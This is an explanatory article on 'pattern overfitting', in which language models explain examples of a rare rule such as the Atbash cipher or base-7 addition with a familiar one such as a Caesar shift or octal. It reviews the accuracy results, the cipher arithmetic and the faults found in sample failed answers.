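# Pattern overfitting in language models: treating an unfamiliar rule as a familiar one

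## What does it mean for a model to treat a new rule as a familiar one?

Pattern overfitting is a reasoning error in which a language model mistakes a rule that is rare in its training text for a well-known rule that does not fit. In the standard example, a model was given ten pairs of words, including "chiro" with "xsril" and "coapt" with "xlzkg", and had to work out how the first word of each pair becomes the second. In all ten pairs, the alphabet is reversed, so a becomes z, b becomes y, and so on. The model instead proposed that every letter moves 21 places along the alphabet, which is right for only one of the five letters in "chiro". *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included this answer among its failure cases and gave the error its name.

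### Models, tokens and rules

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, usually a word or part of a word, and adding it to the text. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of choosing the set of possible tokens, starts from single characters and keeps merging the neighbouring pair that occurs most often. Frequent words therefore end up as one token, while a string like "xsril" is normally split into several.

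This matters because a cipher works on letters, which the model does not receive directly. Models still learn a good deal about spelling, so this may not be the whole problem. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, trained a small classifier to tell whether a token contains a given letter, using the list of numbers that represents the token inside a model. The classifier scored 75.5% on GPT-2 and 84.0% on the larger GPT-J, where guessing would have scored 50%. Both models are old and small by current standards. On a model that Sato and Sasano trained themselves, the classifier did best on tokens of three letters or fewer, and a cipher's output probably breaks mostly into tokens of that length.

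Asking a model to spell out its tokens is a more direct test. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% of tokens exactly right after a few worked examples, while Amber-6.7B spelled only 58.86% right. Every model in that comparison got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later letters. Some wrong cipher answers must therefore come from spelling errors, but such errors don't explain why the wrong answers match a shift cipher.

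*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rule induction from rule application. Induction is working out a plausible rule from examples of inputs and outputs. Application is carrying out a rule on a particular input. In the paper's illustration of induction, which uses lists of numbers, the first two examples fit both "select the smallest item" and "select the first item", and it takes another example to tell these rules apart. In the cipher exercise, induction means getting from the ten pairs to "reverse the alphabet", and application means using that rule to encipher an eleventh word. A model can manage the first without the second, as Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 often could not apply rules it had proposed. The "chiro" case is a failure of induction. Li and colleagues asked for the rule as a short computer program and ran the program themselves, so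 the model's skill at applying its rule did not affect the score.

### Three ciphers and their arithmetic

The exercise has three versions, each with a cipher that gives every letter of the alphabet a fixed replacement. We number the letters from a = 0 to z = 25 and use x for the original letter and y for its replacement. "Mod 26" means that counting wraps around at the end of the alphabet, so 27 becomes 1 and −3 becomes 23.

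A shift cipher, also known as a Caesar cipher, moves every letter the same number of places, k:

y = x + k (mod 26), so y − x is the same for every letter.

Shifting each letter forward by one place (k = 1) turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?", an example from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of what makes tasks hard for language models. The shift by 13, called rot-13, is common online because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

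Atbash reverses the alphabet:

y = 25 − x, so x + y = 25 for every letter.

A solver who suspects a shift cipher must still work out which of 25 possible shifts changed the text. Atbash has no key, so a solver who suspects it has nothing more to find. The formulas are similar, since a shift adds a constant to x and Atbash subtracts x from a constant. Li and colleagues also judge the two ciphers similar in complexity. If a model does much worse on Atbash than on shifts, the difficulty of the rule is therefore not a very good explanation.

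The keyboard cipher, as Li and colleagues use the term, replaces each letter of the alphabet with the letter at the same position in keyboard order. On a QWERTY keyboard a becomes q, b becomes w, c becomes e, and "chiro" becomes "eiokg". Describing this mapping takes a table of 26 entries because no short formula produces it. The cipher is both harder to state and less familiar than a shift, so comparing the two isolates the effect of familiarity less well than comparing a shift with Atbash.

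Now suppose that a solver looks at Atbash pairs and expects a shift. The solver will measure how far each letter has moved:

y − x = (25 − x) − x = 25 − 2x (mod 26).

This apparent shift depends on x, so it changes from letter to letter. For "chiro" it works out as follows.

| Letter | x | y = 25 − x | Replacement | x + y | Apparent shift, y − x (mod 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 2 | 23 | x | 25 | 21 |
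| h | 7 | 18 | s | 25 | 11 |
| i | 8 | 17 | r | 25 | 9 |
| r | 17 | 8 | i | 25 | 17 |
| o | 14 | 11 | l | 25 | 23 |

Every row has the same sum but a different apparent shift. The apparent shift is odd for every letter of the alphabet, because 25 minus the even number 2x is odd, and adding or subtracting 26 keeps it odd. An even shift therefore never agrees with Atbash on any letter. Two letters have the same apparent shift only if they are 13 places apart, because doubling 13 gives 26, a full turn of the alphabet. The 26 letters therefore form 13 pairs, one for each odd number from 1 to 25.

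So no shift matches Atbash on more than 2 of the 26 letters. The shift by 21 matches it only on c and p, and rot-13 matches it only on g and t.

The share can be higher in a particular word, because letters repeat and some are common. The shift by 17, for example, is right on e and r, which occur often in English. Even so, any two letters that are not 13 places apart are enough to rule out every shift. In "chiro", the first two letters are enough, since c has moved 21 places and h has moved 11. The keyboard cipher is almost as far from a shift. The closest shift, by 19, matches it on four letters (f, q, r and s).

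However, two letters cannot prove that the cipher is Atbash, because many other substitution tables also send c to x and h to s. Examples can only exclude rules. Choosing among the remaining rules depends on something else, such as simplicity or the prior, which is how likely each rule seemed before the examples. A strong prior in favour of shifts is sensible, and after the single letter c, a shift by 21 is a good guess. The mistake is to keep that guess after seeing h. Li and colleagues did warn the models that some examples might be wrong, which could excuse an occasional mismatch, but any shift disagrees with Atbash on at least 24 letters of the alphabet.

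### An old rule that is rare to a model

Both ciphers are ancient. Suetonius reports in *The Life of Julius Caesar* that anyone who wanted to read Caesar's confidential letters had to substitute D for A, and so on through the alphabet. Atbash began with the Hebrew alphabet, and the book of Jeremiah uses "Sheshach" for Babylon. According to Leuchter (2004), in *Jeremiah's 70-Year Prophecy and the … Atbash Codes*, scholars disagree about where these codes came from and what they were for.

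Atbash is better described as rare than as new to a model. Encyclopedias and websites explain it in the same kind of text that developers use for training, and the models that Li and colleagues tested solved a fair number of Atbash problems, which they could hardly have done if the rule were beyond them. A model will have come across Atbash, but presumably far less often than shifts. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to a scarcity of such tasks in training data, but they did not count how often either cipher occurs there.

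### Where the term comes from

Li and colleagues use the term "pattern overfitting" when discussing failed answers but do not define it formally. They write that models "default to familiar templates rather than true induction". A familiar template is a well-known rule or solution method that the model falls back on, such as the letter shift, or ordinary base-10 addition when the examples come from a different number system. Pattern overfitting can then be defined as explaining examples of an unfamiliar rule with a familiar rule that does not fit them.

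The name is a little unfortunate, because overfitting already has a meaning in statistics. Google's machine-learning course describes an overfit model as one that makes excellent predictions on its training data and poor ones on new data. Such a model has followed its training data too closely, including the accidental details. In the cipher exercise, an overfit answer in this sense would be a list of the ten example words and their encipherments, which would not help with an eleventh word.

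The model that answered "shift by 21" did nearly the opposite of overfitting in the usual sense. Its rule is general but fails on the examples it was meant to explain, which a statistician would more likely call underfitting. The term "overfitting" makes more sense in relation to the training text than to the ten pairs, because the model applies a pattern common in that text where it does not hold. The definition does not settle whether training actually causes this.

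### What counts as evidence

A low score on a rare rule does not show pattern overfitting. Suppose a model has seen Atbash pairs and must now encipher "chiro". If it writes "xsrjl", it has probably found the right rule and slipped on one letter. If it writes "xcdmj", it has applied a shift by 21, and if it writes "puveb", it has applied rot-13. All three count equally as failures in an accuracy figure, but only the last two point to a familiar rule. Li and colleagues score even more strictly, counting a problem as unsolved if the model's program gets a single test word wrong or does not run.

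Proving the claim therefore requires showing that the model fails on the rare rule and that the failure can be traced to a particular familiar one. Either the wrong answer is the one the familiar rule would give, or the model names that rule as its solution in its written reasoning.

The first kind of mark can be very strong. A random string of five letters would match some shift of "chiro" only about once in 475,000 tries, so a full match is very unlikely to be an accident. The same check works in counterfactual tasks, which change one convention of a common task. In base 9, where a carry happens at nine instead of ten, 27 + 15 is 43. A model that answers 42 has given the base-10 sum, whereas an answer of 44 would be a mistake with no visible connection to base 10.

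Written reasoning needs more careful interpretation because it may not faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. Trying the most common cipher first is sensible, so mentioning a Caesar cipher counts against a model only if its final answer relies on one. The answer did so in the "chiro" case, where the model suggested a Caesar cipher early on, noticed that the shifts were inconsistent, and still settled on a single shift for every letter.

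This standard will miss some cases. If a model falls back on a shift without mentioning it and then makes a mistake in applying it, the wrong answer will not match any rule. Counts of pattern overfitting based on this standard are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

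## What did the experiment that named the failure test and find?

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models can still find a rule when some of the examples are wrong. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar rules came out of the tasks they chose to test this. They published the study in July 2025 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a companion volume to the association's main conference. They report accuracy fairly thoroughly but describe in much less detail what the failed answers had in common.

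### How the test worked

Each problem, like the "chiro" case, gives the model ten pairs of inputs and outputs. The model writes the rule as a Python function that must give the right output for each of ten new inputs. There are 100 problems for each of the three ciphers, 100 for addition in each of three number bases, and 250 for operations on lists of numbers, such as sorting or filtering.

Each figure in this section is an average of three runs in which all ten examples were correct. The prompts apparently still included the warning about wrong examples, since every prompt in the study's appendix has it. For the cipher problems, the figures are for what the study calls "direct output", where the model writes only the function.

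The cipher inputs are single words from a large English word list, and many are obscure ("cuissard", "Phecda"). This makes it hard to pass by copying letter replacements from the examples into a table. In the Atbash problem that contains "chiro", the ten example inputs use only 19 of the 26 letters, leaving out g, k, q, v, x, y and z. A copied table would fail on the first test word containing a g or a y. Atbash swaps letters in pairs (c becomes x and x becomes c), and each missing letter appears in the outputs, so a solver who noticed the pairing could fill all seven gaps. The keyboard cipher has no such symmetry (a becomes q, but q becomes j), so the solver has to recognise the order of the keys.

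### Accuracy on the three ciphers

Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, along with DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All three models date from 2024 and are far less capable than those of late 2026.

| Model | Caesar | Atbash | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 48.0% | 4.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.0% | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.7% | 6.3% | 0.0% |

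Every model scored 20 to 28 percentage points higher on Caesar than on Atbash. With 100 problems per cipher, even the smallest gap is about three times its standard error, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The keyboard column is harder to interpret. GPT-4o almost never solved these problems, as expected for a rule that is both rare and long to write down. DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better on them than on Atbash, though the difference could easily be chance. If the length of the rule were the main obstacle, DeepSeek-V3 should have done much worse on the keyboard cipher.

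All 100 Atbash problems have the same answer and differ only in their words. GPT-4o wrote a correct Atbash function for about half of the word sets, so it could find the rule from some sets but not from others.

### Addition in other number bases

The arithmetic problems are a parallel case. Each input is a sum of two two-digit numbers, and Li and colleagues made sure that every sum involves a carry, because without one the answer looks the same in any base. The models solved none of these problems when they wrote the function directly, so the figures below come from runs with a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the function. The last three columns show how much the correct answer, read as a decimal number, exceeds the decimal sum.

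| Base | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Excess, carry from units only | Excess, carry from tens only | Excess, both carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3% | 83.5% | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| 8 | 22% | 96% | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| 9 | 3% | 81.5% | 1 | 10 | 11 |

Base 8, or octal, is the familiar one because programmers use it. In one respect, the three bases make a better comparison than the ciphers, because the procedure is identical in each apart from a single number. Since 8 lies between 7 and 9, the arithmetic should not make it the easiest. However, Python has a built-in function for writing a number in octal and none for base 7 or base 9, so the octal answer is also slightly easier to program.

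According to Li and colleagues, GPT-4o "persistently misinterprets" base 7 and base 9 as octal or as the decimal sum plus a constant. A little algebra shows how badly these readings fit. In base b, a carry from the units column takes b away from the units and adds 1 to the tens, which a decimal reader counts as 10. The written answer therefore gains 10 − b. A carry from the tens column is worth ten times as much:

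excess = (10 − b) × (u + 10t),

where u is 1 if the units column carries and 0 otherwise, and t is the same for the tens column. In base 9, for example, 27 + 15 is 43, which is 1 more than the decimal sum. But 62 + 54 is 126, which is 10 more, and 27 + 65 is 103, which is 11 more.

"Decimal plus a constant" can thus be right for only one of the three kinds of carry, a partial fit like a shift that happens to match two letters of Atbash. The octal reading is worse because it fits no correct example in base 7 or base 9. The octal sum never exceeds the decimal sum by any of the amounts in the rows for those bases. Base-9 problems can also contain the digit 8, which octal does not have.

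GPT-4o's 22% in base 8 also needs careful interpretation, because a model that defaults to octal will solve some octal problems without inferring anything from the examples.

DeepSeek-V3 solved more than 80% of the problems in every base. It still did best in octal, by more than 12 points, so familiarity may have helped it too. But it rarely failed on the unfamiliar bases, even though base 7 is presumably also rare in its training text. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' broadest conclusion, that the inductive reasoning of current models is essentially pattern matching. DeepSeek-V3 did worse than GPT-4o on both Caesar and Atbash under direct output, so a model can be prone to the failure in one kind of task and rarely show it in another.

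### Is Atbash really no harder than a shift?

Familiarity convincingly explains the cipher gap only if the two rules are about equally hard. Li and colleagues judge that they are, but they did not measure the rules' difficulty.

Atbash should be easier than a shift cipher in one respect, because it has no key to find. Under direct output, a model that treats the text as a shift cipher has to work out the size of the shift without writing anything down. This would have been easier if a few well-known shifts came up often in the test, but Li and colleagues do not report how they chose the shifts.

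Another measure is how much evidence each rule needs. Both ciphers belong to a family of rules with the form

y = ax + b (mod 26),

where x and y are letter positions, as before. A shift has a = 1, and Atbash has a = 25 and b = 25. A solver who assumes a shift needs one letter to find b. A solver who considers the whole family needs two letters, and any two will do unless they are 13 places apart. In "chiro", c (2) becomes x (23) and h (7) becomes s (18). Subtracting one equation from the other gives 5 = −5a, so a is −1, or 25 (mod 26). Putting that back into the first equation gives b = 25. Atbash therefore needs one more letter than a shift does, and the ten example words in that problem contain 75.

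*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by a separate team, ranks the two differently. It places Atbash one difficulty level above rot-13 because Atbash's rule is "slightly more complex". But rot-13 always uses the same shift, so this ranking leaves out the work of finding a key.

Each model received three pairs of plain and enciphered text and had to decode a new text exactly. The experiment used 262 texts per cipher.

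| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 26.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.4% | 14.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.2% | 75.2% |
| o1-mini | 46.2% | 68.3% |
| o1 | 59.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 show the same gap here as in the original study, on a different task and with different text. But o1 and o1-mini, two OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering, did better on Atbash than on rot-13. If Atbash were simply the harder rule, they should have done worse on it too, so this result supports the claim that the two ciphers are similarly complex. The result is also hard to explain by familiarity, since rot-13 is presumably the more common cipher in their training text. Of o1's 105 failures on rot-13, 46 bore little resemblance to the correct text, compared with only 2 of its 55 failures on Atbash. *CipherBank*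 suggests that reasoning models may overthink simple tasks.

The team also tested the models with prompts that described the cipher. GPT-4o then scored 45.4% on rot-13 and 42.0% on Atbash, so most of its gap between the two had come from not finding the rule. DeepSeek-V3's gap narrowed only from about 18 points to 14. Atbash may be somewhat harder for that model to carry out, which would explain part of its low score in *CipherBank*. That difficulty would matter less when the model only has to write a function.

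### How many of the failures were misread shifts?

Li and colleagues report that models mistook both Atbash and the keyboard cipher for Caesar shifts, either in their written reasoning or in comments on their own earlier answers. They include one such answer for Atbash, the "chiro" case, and none for the keyboard cipher. They do not count how many failures involved this mistake.

The cipher accuracies above come from direct output, where GPT-4o failed on about 52 of the 100 Atbash problems and about 95 of the keyboard problems. Direct output contains no written reasoning, so the misreadings that Li and colleagues describe must come from other runs.

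Counting how many Atbash failures came from misreading the cipher as a shift would have been easy, even for direct output. Every answer is meant to be a program, so one could run each failed program on the 26 letters of the alphabet and compare the result with the 25 possible shifts. This would separate shifts from other failures, such as a letter table with gaps, a function that mishandles capital letters, or a program that crashes. Without that count, misread shifts could account for nearly all of the Atbash failures or only a modest share. Li and colleagues have released their code and data, which should make it easier for others to run the check.

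DeepSeek-R1, a model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, solved 65% of the Atbash problems. Li and colleagues inspected failed answers by hand and found that the model still treated the cipher as a shift, but again they did not report how often. They also did not test DeepSeek-R1 on Caesar problems, so their results cannot show that it does worse on the rarer cipher.

*CipherBank* counts errors by type but does not record which wrong rule a model used. Of DeepSeek-V3's 223 failures on Atbash, 92 bore little resemblance to the right text, compared with 21 of its 177 failures on rot-13. These counts fit a model that often failed to find Atbash but usually found rot-13. None of DeepSeek-R1's 108 Atbash failures was of this kind. If it had decoded Atbash with a shift, the result would have been gibberish and should have been counted in that category. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have found the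 rule nearly every time and then made mistakes in details such as names, missing characters or the wording of a sentence.

Both results can be right because the tasks differ. A solver decoding a sentence has an extra check, since only the right rule produces readable English. A model enciphering obscure words can check its rule only against the examples, and Li and colleagues had told it that some of those might be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 may settle on a shift mainly when nothing else in the task makes the error obvious.

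Li and colleagues acknowledge that their cipher and arithmetic tasks are relatively simple and lack variety, and that they did not tune their prompts. The lack of variety is probably the most serious limitation. The experiment uses only two ciphers and two number bases to represent all unfamiliar rules, and DeepSeek-V3 had little trouble with the bases.

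## What goes wrong inside a failed answer?

Li and colleagues print three failed answers, one each for Atbash, base 9 and base 7, with enough of the working to check. They call these answers representative but do not name the model behind each one. Readers cannot tell from three selected answers how often a mistake happens, but they can see where the reasoning departs from the examples, since every example follows the true rule.

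### A shift that fits 11 letters out of 75

The Atbash answer comes from the problem that contains "chiro", and all 75 letter replacements in its ten words are correct. The model suggests a Caesar cipher after looking at one letter, the c of "cuissard", which becomes x. It then measures how far eight letters have shifted.

| Letters | Shift in the answer | True shift, counted backward | True shift, counted forward |
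|---|---|---|---|
| c to x | 23 backward | 5 | 21 |
| t to g | 13 backward | 13 | 13 |
| M to N | 1 forward | 25 | 1 |
| j to q | 7 forward | 19 | 7 |
| P to K | 21 backward | 5 | 21 |
| u to f | 11 backward | 15 | 11 |
| C to X | 21 backward | 5 | 21 |
| W to D | 21 backward | 19 | 7 |

Five of the eight shifts are wrong. For P, u and C, the model gives the right number but the wrong direction. Its numbers for W and lower-case c are wrong whether you count forward or backward. It also gives two different shifts for replacing c with x.

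The model notes that the shifts are inconsistent and suggests that "some examples might be incorrect or that multiple rules are being applied". It then chooses 21 because that shift comes up most often, citing c, P, C and W. But it miscalculates the shift for W, and c and C are the same letter. That leaves c and p, the only two letters for which a shift of 21 gives the same result as Atbash.

The final rule is also inconsistent. The model describes it as a shift of 21 places backward, but then gives a becoming v, which is 21 places forward. The backward shift would be wrong on all 75 letters, while the forward shift is right on 11 (eight c's and three p's). The best possible shift, one place backward, is right on 12. None of the three gets a whole word right.

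The model missed a strong clue in the single word "chiro", where i becomes r and r becomes i. A shift can swap two letters only if applying it twice returns each letter to itself. Only the shift by 13 does that, and i and r are nine places apart. Five other pairs of letters swap in the same way across the ten words.

### Correct sums and a wrong conclusion

In the base-9 answer, the model adds each pair of numbers in decimal and gets all ten sums right. It labels each result "the correct sum" and lists it next to the example's output, such as 52 next to 53 for 38 + 14 and 136 next to 147 for 68 + 68. It then concludes that the output is "consistently 10 more" than the decimal sum.

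The difference is 10 in four of the examples, 11 in another four and 1 in the last two. Carrying in base 9 produces these three amounts, so the examples contained the figures needed to find the rule. The digit 9 is also missing from all thirty numbers in the problem, which would be unusual for ordinary decimal addition.

In the base-7 answer, the model first rules out decimal addition and then tries octal. The printed part covers three examples.

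| Sum | Decimal result | Octal result | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 + 62 | 96 | 116 | 126 |
| 56 + 30 | 86 | 106 | 116 |
| 22 + 25 | 47 | 47 | 50 |

The model calculates all three octal sums correctly, and none matches the output in its example. It still says that the outputs are "indeed" octal sums. When it tested decimal addition, it wrote each result next to the example's output, but it never does this for octal. For 22 + 25, the octal sum is 47, which the model had rejected for that example a few lines earlier.

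### Could a strong prior justify the shift?

One defence of the Atbash answer is that shifts are much more common than Atbash, so a sensible solver should need a lot of evidence before giving one up. Bayes' rule makes it possible to check how much evidence the examples provide:

odds of Atbash after the examples = odds before × (probability of the examples under Atbash ÷ probability under the shift)

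Li and colleagues discuss induction in Bayesian terms but do not apply this rule to a failed answer. The calculation below uses their ten word pairs but is not theirs.

Suppose that each enciphered letter has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that a wrong letter is equally likely to be any of the other 25. A letter that fits a rule then has a probability of 0.9 under that rule, and a letter that doesn't fit has a probability of 0.1 ÷ 25 = 0.004. Each letter that fits Atbash but not the shift therefore favours Atbash by 0.9 ÷ 0.004 = 225 to 1. The 11 letters that fit both rules cancel out, which leaves 64:

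225⁶⁴ ≈ 10¹⁵⁰.

The shift fits the examples best with an error rate of 64 out of 75, or about 85%, far above the assumed 10%. Even if we use 85% for the shift and keep 10% for Atbash, the examples still favour Atbash by about 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. At 85%, the shift also explains very little, since it makes the 75 letters only about a thousand times as probable as picking every letter at random would.

Repeated letters may not be independent evidence, because one mistake in a cipher table would affect every c. If each letter of the alphabet is counted only once, 17 letters still distinguish the rules, and at the 10% error rate they favour Atbash by about 10⁴⁰ to 1. Even a solver who initially thought shifts were a trillion times as likely as Atbash should then favour Atbash by about 10²⁸ to 1, so no reasonable prior explains the answer.

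A preference for simple rules does not explain the error either. Both rules are short, but the shift gets 64 letters wrong and needs a correction for each. Language models also do not reliably look for the simplest explanation, according to *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025). Sun and Saparov gave seven models descriptions of made-up worlds, with categories such as "wumpus" arranged in a tree and some of the facts missing. The models had to propose the missing facts that would explain a list of observations. Sun and Saparov scored separately whether the proposals explained every observation and whether they were the simplest that did.

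With one missing fact and a tree one level deep, all seven models scored above 80% on both measures. In deeper trees with several missing facts, they often used more assumptions than necessary to explain the observations. Some answers repeated an observation as its own explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3, two reasoning models from OpenAI, did better than the older Llama 3 70B but still found an adequate explanation more often than the simplest one. Unlike the Atbash answer, these flawed explanations did fit the observations.

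### The right rule never comes up

Three faults appear in the failed answers: the model never considers the right rule, it miscalculates some of the evidence, and it accepts a rule that the evidence contradicts. Only the Atbash answer has all three. In the arithmetic answers, the individual sums are correct.

Miscalculation probably matters least, even for Atbash. If the model had measured all eight shifts correctly, 21 would still have been the most common, with three occurrences to two for 7. A solver who picks the most common shift would have reached the same answer.

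Failing to consider the right rule seems more important. The printed answers don't mention base 7, base 9 or reversing the alphabet. In the base-7 problem, the model goes from base 10 to base 8 and stops there. The odds calculated above only help a solver who is considering Atbash. A solver who considers only shifts can use the examples only to choose among them, and 21 is a nearly optimal choice because it matches 11 letters, while the best possible shift matches 12.

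An experiment with much simpler rules suggests that language models tend to stay within one family of rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, used inputs at 16 ordered positions, each labeled 0 or 1. Under the basic rules, every position from some threshold upward is labeled 1. The richer rules add an upper limit, beyond which the labels return to 0. An observer who considers only thresholds would see those zeros as anomalies. Some labels were wrong at random, so a single anomaly could be noise.

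The researchers tested 14 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared their predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. After anomalies at three positions, the models made only 9% to 43% of the adjustment that the evidence warranted. A Bayesian reasoner that gave the richer rules a prior of 0.5% would have made more than 80% of it, so a low prior cannot account for the weak response. The models also changed their predictions for positions well below the upper limit, as if they had moved the threshold instead of adding a limit. This resembles choosing the best available shift for Atbash pairs. However, these models are small, and Li, Chen and colleagues did not test ciphers.

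Some failures are almost the reverse of pattern overfitting, because the right rule is ordinary and some of the rules the model proposes are strange. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), a guessing game, a model is given three words, such as the names of three vertebrates, and has to find the broader category they belong to, such as "animal". It can test other sets of three words before it guesses. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75 of 100 games. In 92% of the games it lost, it had at some point proposed a rule about the spelling of the words, such as all of them having three vowels.

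### Accepting a rule that does not fit

The third fault is the hardest to excuse, because a solver can see that a proposed rule fails without knowing the right one. The model could have applied its shift to "coapt" and compared the result with the output.

In the Atbash case, the prompt's warning that "some examples may be wrong" made the mistake easier to make. With that warning, a mismatch could mean that either the rule or the example was wrong, so the model could keep its rule by blaming the example. The model's remark about incorrect examples closely follows the wording of the warning.

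The warning covers only some of the examples, but the shift by 21 fits none of the ten. Even in the noisiest version of the test, only three examples in ten were wrong. A solver who took the warning seriously would count the examples each rule leaves unexplained and doubt a rule well before the count reached ten. Li and colleagues report no runs without the warning, so its effect on the failure rate is unknown. The warning cannot be the whole cause, because in the two arithmetic answers the model reports a match that isn't there, without ever appealing to wrong examples.

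In other experiments, some models recognised contrary evidence but still kept their conclusion. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, built conversations around invented words such as "Kitylu", so that models could not rely on facts they already knew. Each conversation begins with general rules and a conclusion for the model to judge. New facts arrive one at a time, and after each one the model is asked whether the conclusion still holds. In conversations about rules with exceptions, it is also asked whether the fact strengthened or weakened the case.

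In those conversations, GPT-5.1 almost always answered correctly when a new fact supported a conclusion it had accepted, but it was right only 3.5% of the time when the fact defeated the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the case but withdrew the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. Similarly, in the Atbash answer, the model notes that the shifts are inconsistent but proposes a single shift anyway. However, Qwen3-32B handled supporting and defeating facts about equally well with extended reasoning, compared with a gap of 67 percentage points without it. GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, but its gap was just as large as Qwen3-32B's without reasoning.

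Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar split between prediction and decision. In one version of their task, a model could pay to switch to a predictor that also allowed for the richer rules. At the points where switching was the best choice, the models' own predictions had already moved toward the richer rule 53% to 65% of the time. Yet ten of the thirteen models in this version never switched at those points.

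Evidence from longer scientific tasks suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) analysed agents built on three models across eight scientific domains. In 68% of the written records, the agent gathered evidence and then did not use it. In only 26% did the agent revise a belief after evidence refuted it. Some tasks required little more than following a known procedure, which may leave few beliefs to revise. But in tasks that depended on testing hypotheses, 60% of the records still contained unused evidence. The exact percentages deserve some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models studied, also labelled the steps in these records.

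*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested the use of evidence more directly by changing the data behind questions about cells and genes. When the researchers removed the evidence for the original answer, agents based on Claude detected that it was gone but still earned 77% of the credit for giving that answer. An agent may have good reason to trust general biological knowledge over one odd dataset, but when the researchers reversed the evidence, most of the runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict.

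Models that can choose their own tests also tend to pick ones that fit their current guess. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a psychology experiment in which the player sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule and tries out further sets of three. The hidden rule is usually broader than the player's first guess. When the guess is too narrow, every set that fits it also fits the hidden rule, so only a set that breaks the guess can expose the mistake.

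For every ten sets that fitted their current guess, the eleven models tried only about one to seven that didn't. Models that more often tried sets that didn't fit their guess also found more of the rules, and Bertolazzi and colleagues report the same relationship in their word game. Reasoning can evidently help in other ways too, since turning it on for Qwen3-32B in the number game raised the model's success rate from 33% to 41% even though it tried even fewer sets that didn't fit its guess.

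None of this explains why a model would keep treating an Atbash cipher as a shift cipher, since it had no tests to choose and the contrary evidence was already in the prompt. Overconfidence is a more plausible link between the tasks. In a Hugging Face benchmark based on the card game Eleusis, models tried to discover which cards a secret rule allows and rated their confidence in their best guess at every turn. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro was much better calibrated and rarely made a wrong guess, so overconfidence also varies between models.

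### Does the written reasoning show how the model chose its rule?

The three faults describe only what the models wrote, and the base-7 answer gives particular reason to doubt that the written reasoning produced the rule. Its octal results contradict its conclusion in all three printed examples, so the model probably didn't derive the conclusion from them. In the Atbash answer, the model mentions a Caesar cipher after one letter, before it has measured any shift. In both cases, the model may have leaned toward a familiar rule from the start, and its calculations may have had little influence on the outcome.

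A model's stated view of evidence can also depend on the order in which it answers questions. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked whether the conclusion still held and then whether the new fact had weakened it. When they reversed the two questions, Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning recognised only 41% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, down from 80%. Since only the order changed, the model's stated view does not simply report a fixed judgement of the evidence.

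A researcher could test how much the working matters by editing it. They could correct the five wrong shifts in the Atbash answer, or add the true outputs beside the octal results in the base-7 answer, and let the model continue from there. If the model still chose the same rule, the errors in the working would not be the cause. Li and colleagues do not report such a test. The answers behind their main cipher scores contain no working, so they can show that the model used a wrong rule but not which of the three faults led to it.

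## When does steady accuracy show that a model has inferred a rule?

A model that stays accurate when some of its examples are wrong may have inferred the rule from the good ones, or it may have known the rule already. All 100 Atbash problems used by Li and colleagues have the same solution, so a program that ignored the examples and always returned Atbash would score 100% however many examples were wrong. Li and colleagues use the term "pseudo-robustness" for stable accuracy that depends on prior knowledge of the rule. A plainer name is "apparent robustness".

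### How a familiar rule survives wrong examples

At 10% noise, Li and colleagues deliberately gave one of the ten examples in each problem an output that breaks the rule. At 30% noise, they did this for three examples. For the ciphers, they made these noisy examples by replacing letters in the correct output with other letters chosen at random. They don't say how many letters they replaced in each word.

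Noise of this kind leaves most of the evidence usable. The ten words in the "chiro" problem have 75 letters, so if three words of average length turned into gibberish, about 52 letters would still be right. In a Caesar problem, those 52 letters would all have moved the same number of places, while the rest would have moved by many different distances. A solver who considers only shifts would easily find the right one. In an Atbash problem, the positions of each of the 52 letters and its replacement would add up to 25, which is just as easy to spot for a solver who thinks of adding them.

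Noise should therefore barely reduce a good solver's accuracy on either cipher. But the Caesar problems can't show how good a solver is, because a solver that considers only shifts does as well on them as one that considers many kinds of rule. Their results differ only on Atbash. It is legitimate for a model to expect a shift, and it still has to find the size of the shift from the examples, but steady accuracy on Caesar doesn't show whether the model could find a rule it did not expect.

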